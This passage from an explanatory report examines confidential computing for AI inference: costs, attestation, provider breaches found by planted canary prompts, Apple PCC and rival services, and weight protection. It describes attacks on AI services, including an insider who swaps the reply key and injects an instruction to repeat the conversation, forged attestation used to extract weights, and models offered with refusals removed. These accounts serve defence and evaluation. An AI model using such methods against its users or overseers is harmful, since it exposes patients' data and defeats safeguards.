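The researchers also compared the cost per million tokens, using Google's 2025 prices for spare capacity. When handling one request at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as a processor with TDX, because the small model left most of the GPU idle. The costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests. Prompt length mattered even more. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length took the H100 from 86% more expensive than the processor to 10% cheaper.

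A hospital that summarises a few short notes an hour with a small model might therefore save money by avoiding GPUs. It would also keep the weights and the KV cache in encrypted memory, which the H100 doesn't offer. The GPU is cheaper for a busy service or one that needs a large model.

### Start-up, attestation and lost tools

Schambach and colleagues ran attestation 100 times for a TDX machine with an H200 and measured an average of 1.16 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same machine and had Intel's certificates stored in advance, so a check over a network would take longer. They also skipped a few checks that the verifier didn't yet support.

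Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds nothing to individual requests. This is true if the client trusts a result from when the VM started. A client that demands new evidence from both chips for every connection has to wait each time it connects, though it can then send many requests over the same connection. On multi-GPU B300 servers, the host also needs 10 to 20 seconds to assign a group of GPUs to a VM.

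Developers lose some of the tools they use to make software faster. Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters and Nvidia's tracing of individual GPU operations. It also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, which can return negative durations. Some serving software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of an operation, so it may choose badly until somebody patches it to use another clock. Developers can do much of their tuning on an ordinary server, but they can't examine delays that appear only in confidential mode as closely.

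Confidential GPUs also take more care to benchmark. The B200 researchers found that programs run earlier could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state, and that one early test showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%. They restarted the machine before each later run.

Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's memory, which is less than half a percent. It can also increase the energy used per token, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes energy use as unaffected because the GPU draws no more power and sometimes less. A GPU that is waiting draws less power but also produces fewer tokens. In the unpatched test with 64 requests, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took about 29% more energy.

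### From lost speed to money

When throughput falls, the cost per token rises by a slightly larger percentage. A server that loses 15% of its throughput delivers 85% of its normal output, so the operator needs 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times as many servers for the same work. The 17.7% that Wang and colleagues give for Mistral is therefore the right figure for a budget, although the server lost only 15.0% of its throughput. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity for similar H100 services, then testing with the service's real traffic.

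Rental prices vary by provider and contract, so the following figures assume $4 per GPU per hour in both modes. The throughputs come from the B200 tests.

| Service | Ordinary cost per million output tokens | Confidential cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 64 requests, unpatched | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, 32 requests | $1.81 | $1.84 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, 32 requests | $3.44 | $3.54 |

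For MiniMax-M2.7, confidential mode adds 2–3% to the cost, while renting eight GPUs instead of four nearly doubles it. In confidential mode, Hopper servers can assign a customer only one GPU or all eight, which quadruples the bill for a customer whose model needs two. That customer could rent just two on a B300 server, which can assign GPUs in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang confirmed this for groups of two.

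A provider may also charge more for a confidential machine than for an ordinary one. If the price is 10% higher and throughput falls by 3%, the cost per token rises by about 13%. Customers should compare quotes for the same GPU in both modes and ask which version of the serving software the provider used for its performance figures.

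## AI inference services that use confidential computing

A hospital that wants confidential inference can rent a confidential GPU and build the service itself, or buy the service from another company. Most AI services offer contractual promises instead of confidential computing. A common contract term is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts or replies once a request is complete. In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos published evidence that such a promise can guarantee little.

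### What contracts leave unchecked

Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes how Dragos tested whether people were reading prompts sent to AI services. From July to November, it sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services, each containing unique web links and working keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

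*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tested some of the keys planted in them within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. A provider that stores nothing still has each prompt in memory while it works on the reply, so an intruder can copy the prompt from there.

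Some leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest reseller, who can log the prompts. Several of these resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

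A thief who copied prompts without using the bait keys would have gone unnoticed, so three breaches is a minimum. An opened link is weaker evidence of a breach than a used key, because it may only mean that the provider's own software scanned the prompt.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. It also withdrew ZDR status, in some cases as a precaution, from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for individual models (OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026)). OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests itself, which will catch some providers that break their promises, but only after prompts have leaked.

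### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. PCC brings the iPhone's security design to servers. The first PCC servers used only Apple chips, with a Secure Enclave and a start-up process that loads only signed code.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and may not keep it. Technical measures must enforce this, because a policy alone could change or fail. Apple's staff get no special access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers must be able to check all of this.

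Suppose a patient asks an iPhone to summarise a letter from the hospital, and the phone needs PCC's help:

1. The phone asks Apple for available servers. Its message names the model it needs but not the user or the device, and includes a single-use credential. A relay run by another company forwards the message, so Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address.
2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, replies with a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't choose particular servers for a particular person.
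3. The phone checks each server's certificate and measurement. The measurement has to match a software release in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the letter with a key, then encrypts that key for the servers that passed the check. The relay and the load balancer cannot read the letter.
5. One of the servers decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The credential must show that the phone may use the service without revealing which phone it is. Apple uses RSA blind signatures, which let it sign a number without seeing it. A toy version uses remainders after division by 33. Apple publishes the number 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. The phone picks 17 as its credential and 2 as a disguise. It multiplies 17 by 2<sup>3</sup> to get 136, and sends Apple the remainder, 4. Apple confirms that the phone is entitled to the service, raises 4 to the power of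 7 and returns the remainder, 16. The phone divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 8, which is Apple's signature on 17.

Later the phone sends 17 and 8 with a request. Anyone can verify the signature by raising 8 to the published power of 3, which gives 512, and checking that the remainder is 17. Apple saw only 4 and 16 when it signed. A suitable disguise could connect those two numbers to any other valid credential, so Apple can't tell which phone received this one.

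The program that runs the model deletes a request's data after completing the request, and the server regularly replaces the memory areas that handled user data in case any remains. At each restart, the Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the server's data storage and keeps no copy of the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Engineers at an ordinary cloud company can log in to a live server to fix a fault, and may see or copy users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Engineers receive only measurements and error reports of types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. They can't add debugging tools later, because the server runs only code that Apple has signed and the Secure Enclave has loaded.

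**Making users hard to target.** Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server, an attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, and tries to limit what the attacker would gain. If PCC had 2,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt 0.5% of requests. To steer a particular user's requests to that server, the attacker would have to compromise both the outside relay and Apple's load balancer.

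The protection weakens as a user sends more requests. In this example, someone who sends 100 requests has a 39% chance that at least one is readable on the compromised server. The attacker wouldn't know from the routing data whose request it was, but the hospital's letter probably contains the patient's name.

Apple also tries to catch tampering before a server goes into use. It photographs the components at high resolution, seals the machine and arms a tamper switch. Several teams check each server again at the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server must pass these checks before it gets the certificate that phones require.

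Apple promised to publish every production release of its server software as compiled program files, along with some of the most security-critical source code. Researchers can run a slightly modified version on a Mac, and Apple pays them for finding serious flaws. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing its files, and until then researchers can see that a new version exists but can't examine it. Users also have to trust Apple to design the chip, sign the server software and write the phone software that checks the servers.

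*PCC* (2024), an early review of the design by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the work exceptional and says it goes beyond most other cloud AI services. Its full title adds that PCC is "not without flaws".

### Private Cloud Compute outside Apple's buildings

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

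In addition to the standard protections, Apple counts the host's software, from the firmware to the operating system, as part of the trusted computing base and applies its rules on publication and staff access to that software. Attacks such as TDXdown, which need a malicious hypervisor, become harder if the hypervisor must also match a published version.

For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. This should help against attacks like TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted Intel's attestation keys. An attacker who forged an Intel report would still have to defeat the second company's check.

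Apple also keeps a permanent public record of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. If phones check this record, it works like *TEE Anchor*'s signatures, blocking reports forged with a key from an unlisted machine. The second root of trust also makes forgery harder for an insider with access to a listed machine.

A separate confidential VM that receives no outside input holds the keys that servers use to prove their identity. Within the main VM, one isolated process reads incoming network data first, so a malformed request doesn't immediately reach the model server.

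This version of PCC shows how much a careful operator adds to the chip makers' products. It is also less mature than the other version. Apple introduced it as a preview and said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

### Meta, Google and Cohere

Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Messages are encrypted between users' phones, so Meta normally can't read them, but a model on a server needs the unencrypted text. The service has run since 2025 on AMD confidential VMs and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Like PCC, it uses an outside relay to hide users' internet addresses and is designed to keep nothing after the reply. Its outside audit missed the relay weakness in attested TLS, which was still open in September 2026, according to the researchers who found it.

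Google's Private AI Compute is a similar service for AI features on Pixel phones. It launched in November 2025 and runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it before launch and found problems including a timing leak in the relay that could reveal a user's identity under some conditions. Google considered the risk low.

In September 2026 Google announced a persistent memory layer for Private AI Compute, which lets an assistant use what it learned on one device when the user switches to another (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Apple's design rules out such a feature. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes the memory layer as a plan.

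Memories that an AI service stores about a user are harder to protect than a single request. Apple discards the encryption key at each restart, but Google can't do this because the user will need the data again. The service has to release each user's key only to software that passes attestation, including future versions of that software. It also has to prevent anyone from restoring an old copy of the data that contains something the user has since deleted, such as a diagnosis.

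Customers who want to run their own model can already rent a confidential H100 GPU from Microsoft Azure, which pairs it with an AMD confidential VM, or from Google Cloud, which pairs it with Intel TDX. The cloud company provides the isolated machine, and the hospital or its supplier chooses the model, the serving software and the logging rules. This gives the hospital the most control but makes its engineers responsible for every setting.

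Cohere's **Model Vault** gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026, the company added confidential computing at no extra charge. The feature uses TDX or SEV-SNP with Nvidia GPUs. Neither Cohere nor the cloud company should be able to see customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

Cohere has registered the expected measurements with Intel's attestation service, which checks each VM as it starts. The company also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can look for logging or leaks. Until it does, customers can't check what the approved program does with a prompt.

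Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at start-up. Cohere also says data stays protected in memory and is decrypted only where the hardware has to process it, but on H100 and B200 GPUs, "protected" can only mean access control, not encryption.

| Service | Hardware | Aims to keep out | Outsiders can inspect | Users still trust | State in late 2026 |
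|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's data centres | Apple chips | Apple's staff | Program files, some source code | Apple's chips, signatures and phone software | Running |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan | Apple's and Google's staff | Program files | Apple's software and several chip makers | Preview from June |
| Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPUs | Meta's staff | Results of outside audits | AMD, Nvidia and Meta's software | Running |
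| Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | Google's staff | Results of an outside review | Google's chips and software | Running; memory planned |
| Azure and Google Cloud GPU machines | H100 with SEV-SNP or TDX | The cloud company's staff | Whatever the customer publishes | Chip makers, data-centre security, the customer's own software | Running |
| Model Vault | TDX or SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPUs | Cohere's and the cloud company's staff | Attestation reports; serving software planned | Chip makers and Cohere's software | Running since September |

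Few public figures show how widely confidential computing is used. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and 57% were testing it. The survey covers every use, from databases to payments, so the share running AI models this way must be smaller. For inference alone, the best numbers come from Phala, which sells only confidential inference. In the month to 11 November 2026, it handled about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, at most 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion that OpenRouter processes daily (Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

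### Leaks from software inside and around the TEE

Phala's traffic from OpenRouter stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed, but Miller says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't protecting it. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was also outside the TEE. An open-source developer had earlier reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software in bypass mode.

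A client that checks the server before encrypting each prompt should refuse a machine in bypass mode. But a customer who goes through an aggregator usually leaves that check to someone else. Dragos points out that every company along the way can see the entire prompt and reply.

In the same month, an attacker got inside a TEE at NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference. The company served its models with SGLang, which has a function for updating a model's weights over the network. This function can run code contained in the data it receives, so it should require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Its proxy, the program that receives requests from outside, was supposed to block access to the function, but a second bug let the attacker's request through.

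The attacker could then run code on one server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have observed requests on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 older AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Intel's and Nvidia's hardware worked as designed throughout. Attestation wouldn't have warned customers, because the vulnerable software was the version they expected.

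NEAR AI publishes its code and settings, and an outside app company, teemoon, had nearly found the problem. It noted in August that the control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one function could run code. Publishing code lets outsiders look for flaws, but someone has to review it carefully, and attackers can read it too.

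Volunteers do most of the checking of the smaller providers' software. The toolkit dstack, which both NEAR AI and Phala build on, had a professional audit in 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of these providers' software, and of no bug bounty programme that covers it. He says his own review was one of four that missed a flaw in Venice, a service that resells confidential inference.

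Venice's app encrypts the prompt for the TEE, but sends the key for encrypting the reply in a header outside the encrypted message. Venice's server rewrites this header on every request, so a dishonest employee could replace the key with their own, and the TEE would encrypt the hospital's summary for that employee. KTibow, the researcher who found the flaw, says an insider could also add an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, and so obtain the record too. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted message would stop anyone from swapping it in transit.

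A confidential service may keep its KV cache between a user's questions to answer the next one faster. The VM then has to encrypt any part of the cache that leaves protected memory, and the service has to delete the cache when the session ends. Each customer needs a separate cache, so the server sometimes repeats work when many customers begin with the same instructions.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

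AI companies try to detect customers who use their models to write malware, run scams or plan attacks. Usually, software flags suspicious prompts and an employee reads some of them, which requires the company to keep readable copies. Customers with confidential data dislike this. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after a change to its data retention policy.

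Security monitoring can break a privacy promise. The Chinese AI company MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of those requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax has since turned the system off on the affected routes, and says it found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached outsiders. Opening a private link can reveal that someone was using it, or trigger an action on the site it leads to.

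A service can avoid this by running the classifier, the program that flags suspicious prompts, inside the TEE. The classifier reads the unencrypted prompt, and only its verdict leaves. The verdict must contain little information, but even yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a lot if the company can secretly change the rules. It can ask whether a prompt mentions a certain patient, then whether it mentions a certain illness, and twenty such answers are enough to pick one out of a million possibilities. The classifier and its rules must therefore be part of the measured software, and the public log must show every change. Publishing the rules in full would help people evade them, so a company might show them only to an auditor.

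Without human review, a misuse classifier's mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose ten requests in a million are attempts at misuse, and the classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. An employee who could read the prompts would quickly clear most of the wrongly flagged customers. A company that sees only the flags has to block innocent customers, ignore most warnings or ask customers to explain themselves.

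Providers have chosen different answers:

- **OpenAI** automates the review. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an option that combines ZDR with automated safety checks, so that staff can complete a review without seeing the content. It belongs to the same package as Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November. The company says that outsiders will be able to verify the protected environment (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026).
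- **Anthropic** hands the warnings to the customer. Under a scheme for businesses abbreviated EFS, announced in September, data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. Automated monitoring reports directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.
- **Apple** separates people from requests. It can decide which devices get credentials, but the blind signatures prevent it from connecting a particular prompt to a user. If it detected a harmful prompt, it couldn't use the credential to find out whom to block.
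- **NEAR AI** has opened cybersecurity models with their refusals removed to every account, and says that it enforces limits elsewhere.

Anthropic's approach sends misuse warnings to the customer, which suits a hospital that wants to know whether an employee is misusing the model but helps much less when the customer is the one misusing it. 凤凰网 describes EFS as a system in which the provider cannot see the data, but the features it lists concern storage, keys and review, and don't establish who can read a prompt in memory while the model is answering. OpenAI's Private Inference keeps the company involved and also protects the prompt during that step, but it is still in alpha testing and has no published price.

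Neither approach easily catches someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. To connect the requests, a service has to store earlier prompts, but a service like PCC deletes each one after answering it. It could keep a running risk score for each account inside the TEE, but that would require storing data tied to a user, which Apple designed PCC to avoid.

### Protecting the weights

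Protecting a model's weights and protecting prompts require different products. When a hospital runs a closed model on its own server, the developer risks having the hospital's staff copy the weights.

Some companies already sell AI inference that uses confidential computing. Google offers Gemini on Nvidia Blackwell servers in customers' own data centres, where confidential mode protects the model from whoever runs the machine. Anthropic's 2025 work is a design for protecting weights and prompts together, and Nvidia's March 2026 reference architecture is a design for server makers and cloud companies to build from. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal serves the same purpose on rented dedicated servers.

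On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines its AI chips with AMD processors for confidential inference. AMD's SEV technology checks each TPU's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory. Selected customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google claims almost no loss of speed. But its documentation still said that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential VMs, so the system does not appear to be in general use yet.

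A server in the customer's building is the hardest case for confidential computing. The customer controls the firmware and can open the machine in private, which is all that attacks like DDRop and Mior require. An attacker can use a forged attestation report to get the weights' decryption key sent to their own VM, then copy the decrypted weights to a disk without having to read them out of the GPU.

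The 8tx uses AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, on which researchers demonstrated Mior, so a developer should require the repaired firmware before releasing a key. Apple's measures for Google's data centres (a second root of trust and a list of approved machines) would make forgery harder here too, but they would be less effective than at Google because the customer can work on an approved machine for as long as they like.

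The developer can also choose customers who are less likely to steal the weights. A hospital or government ministry is bound by a contract, has a reputation to protect and has little use for stolen weights, whereas a rival AI company has an obvious motive to take them. TechRadar notes that key security details of the 8tx remain unpublished, so outside researchers can't yet judge how much the protection depends on the hardware and how much on the buyer's trustworthiness.
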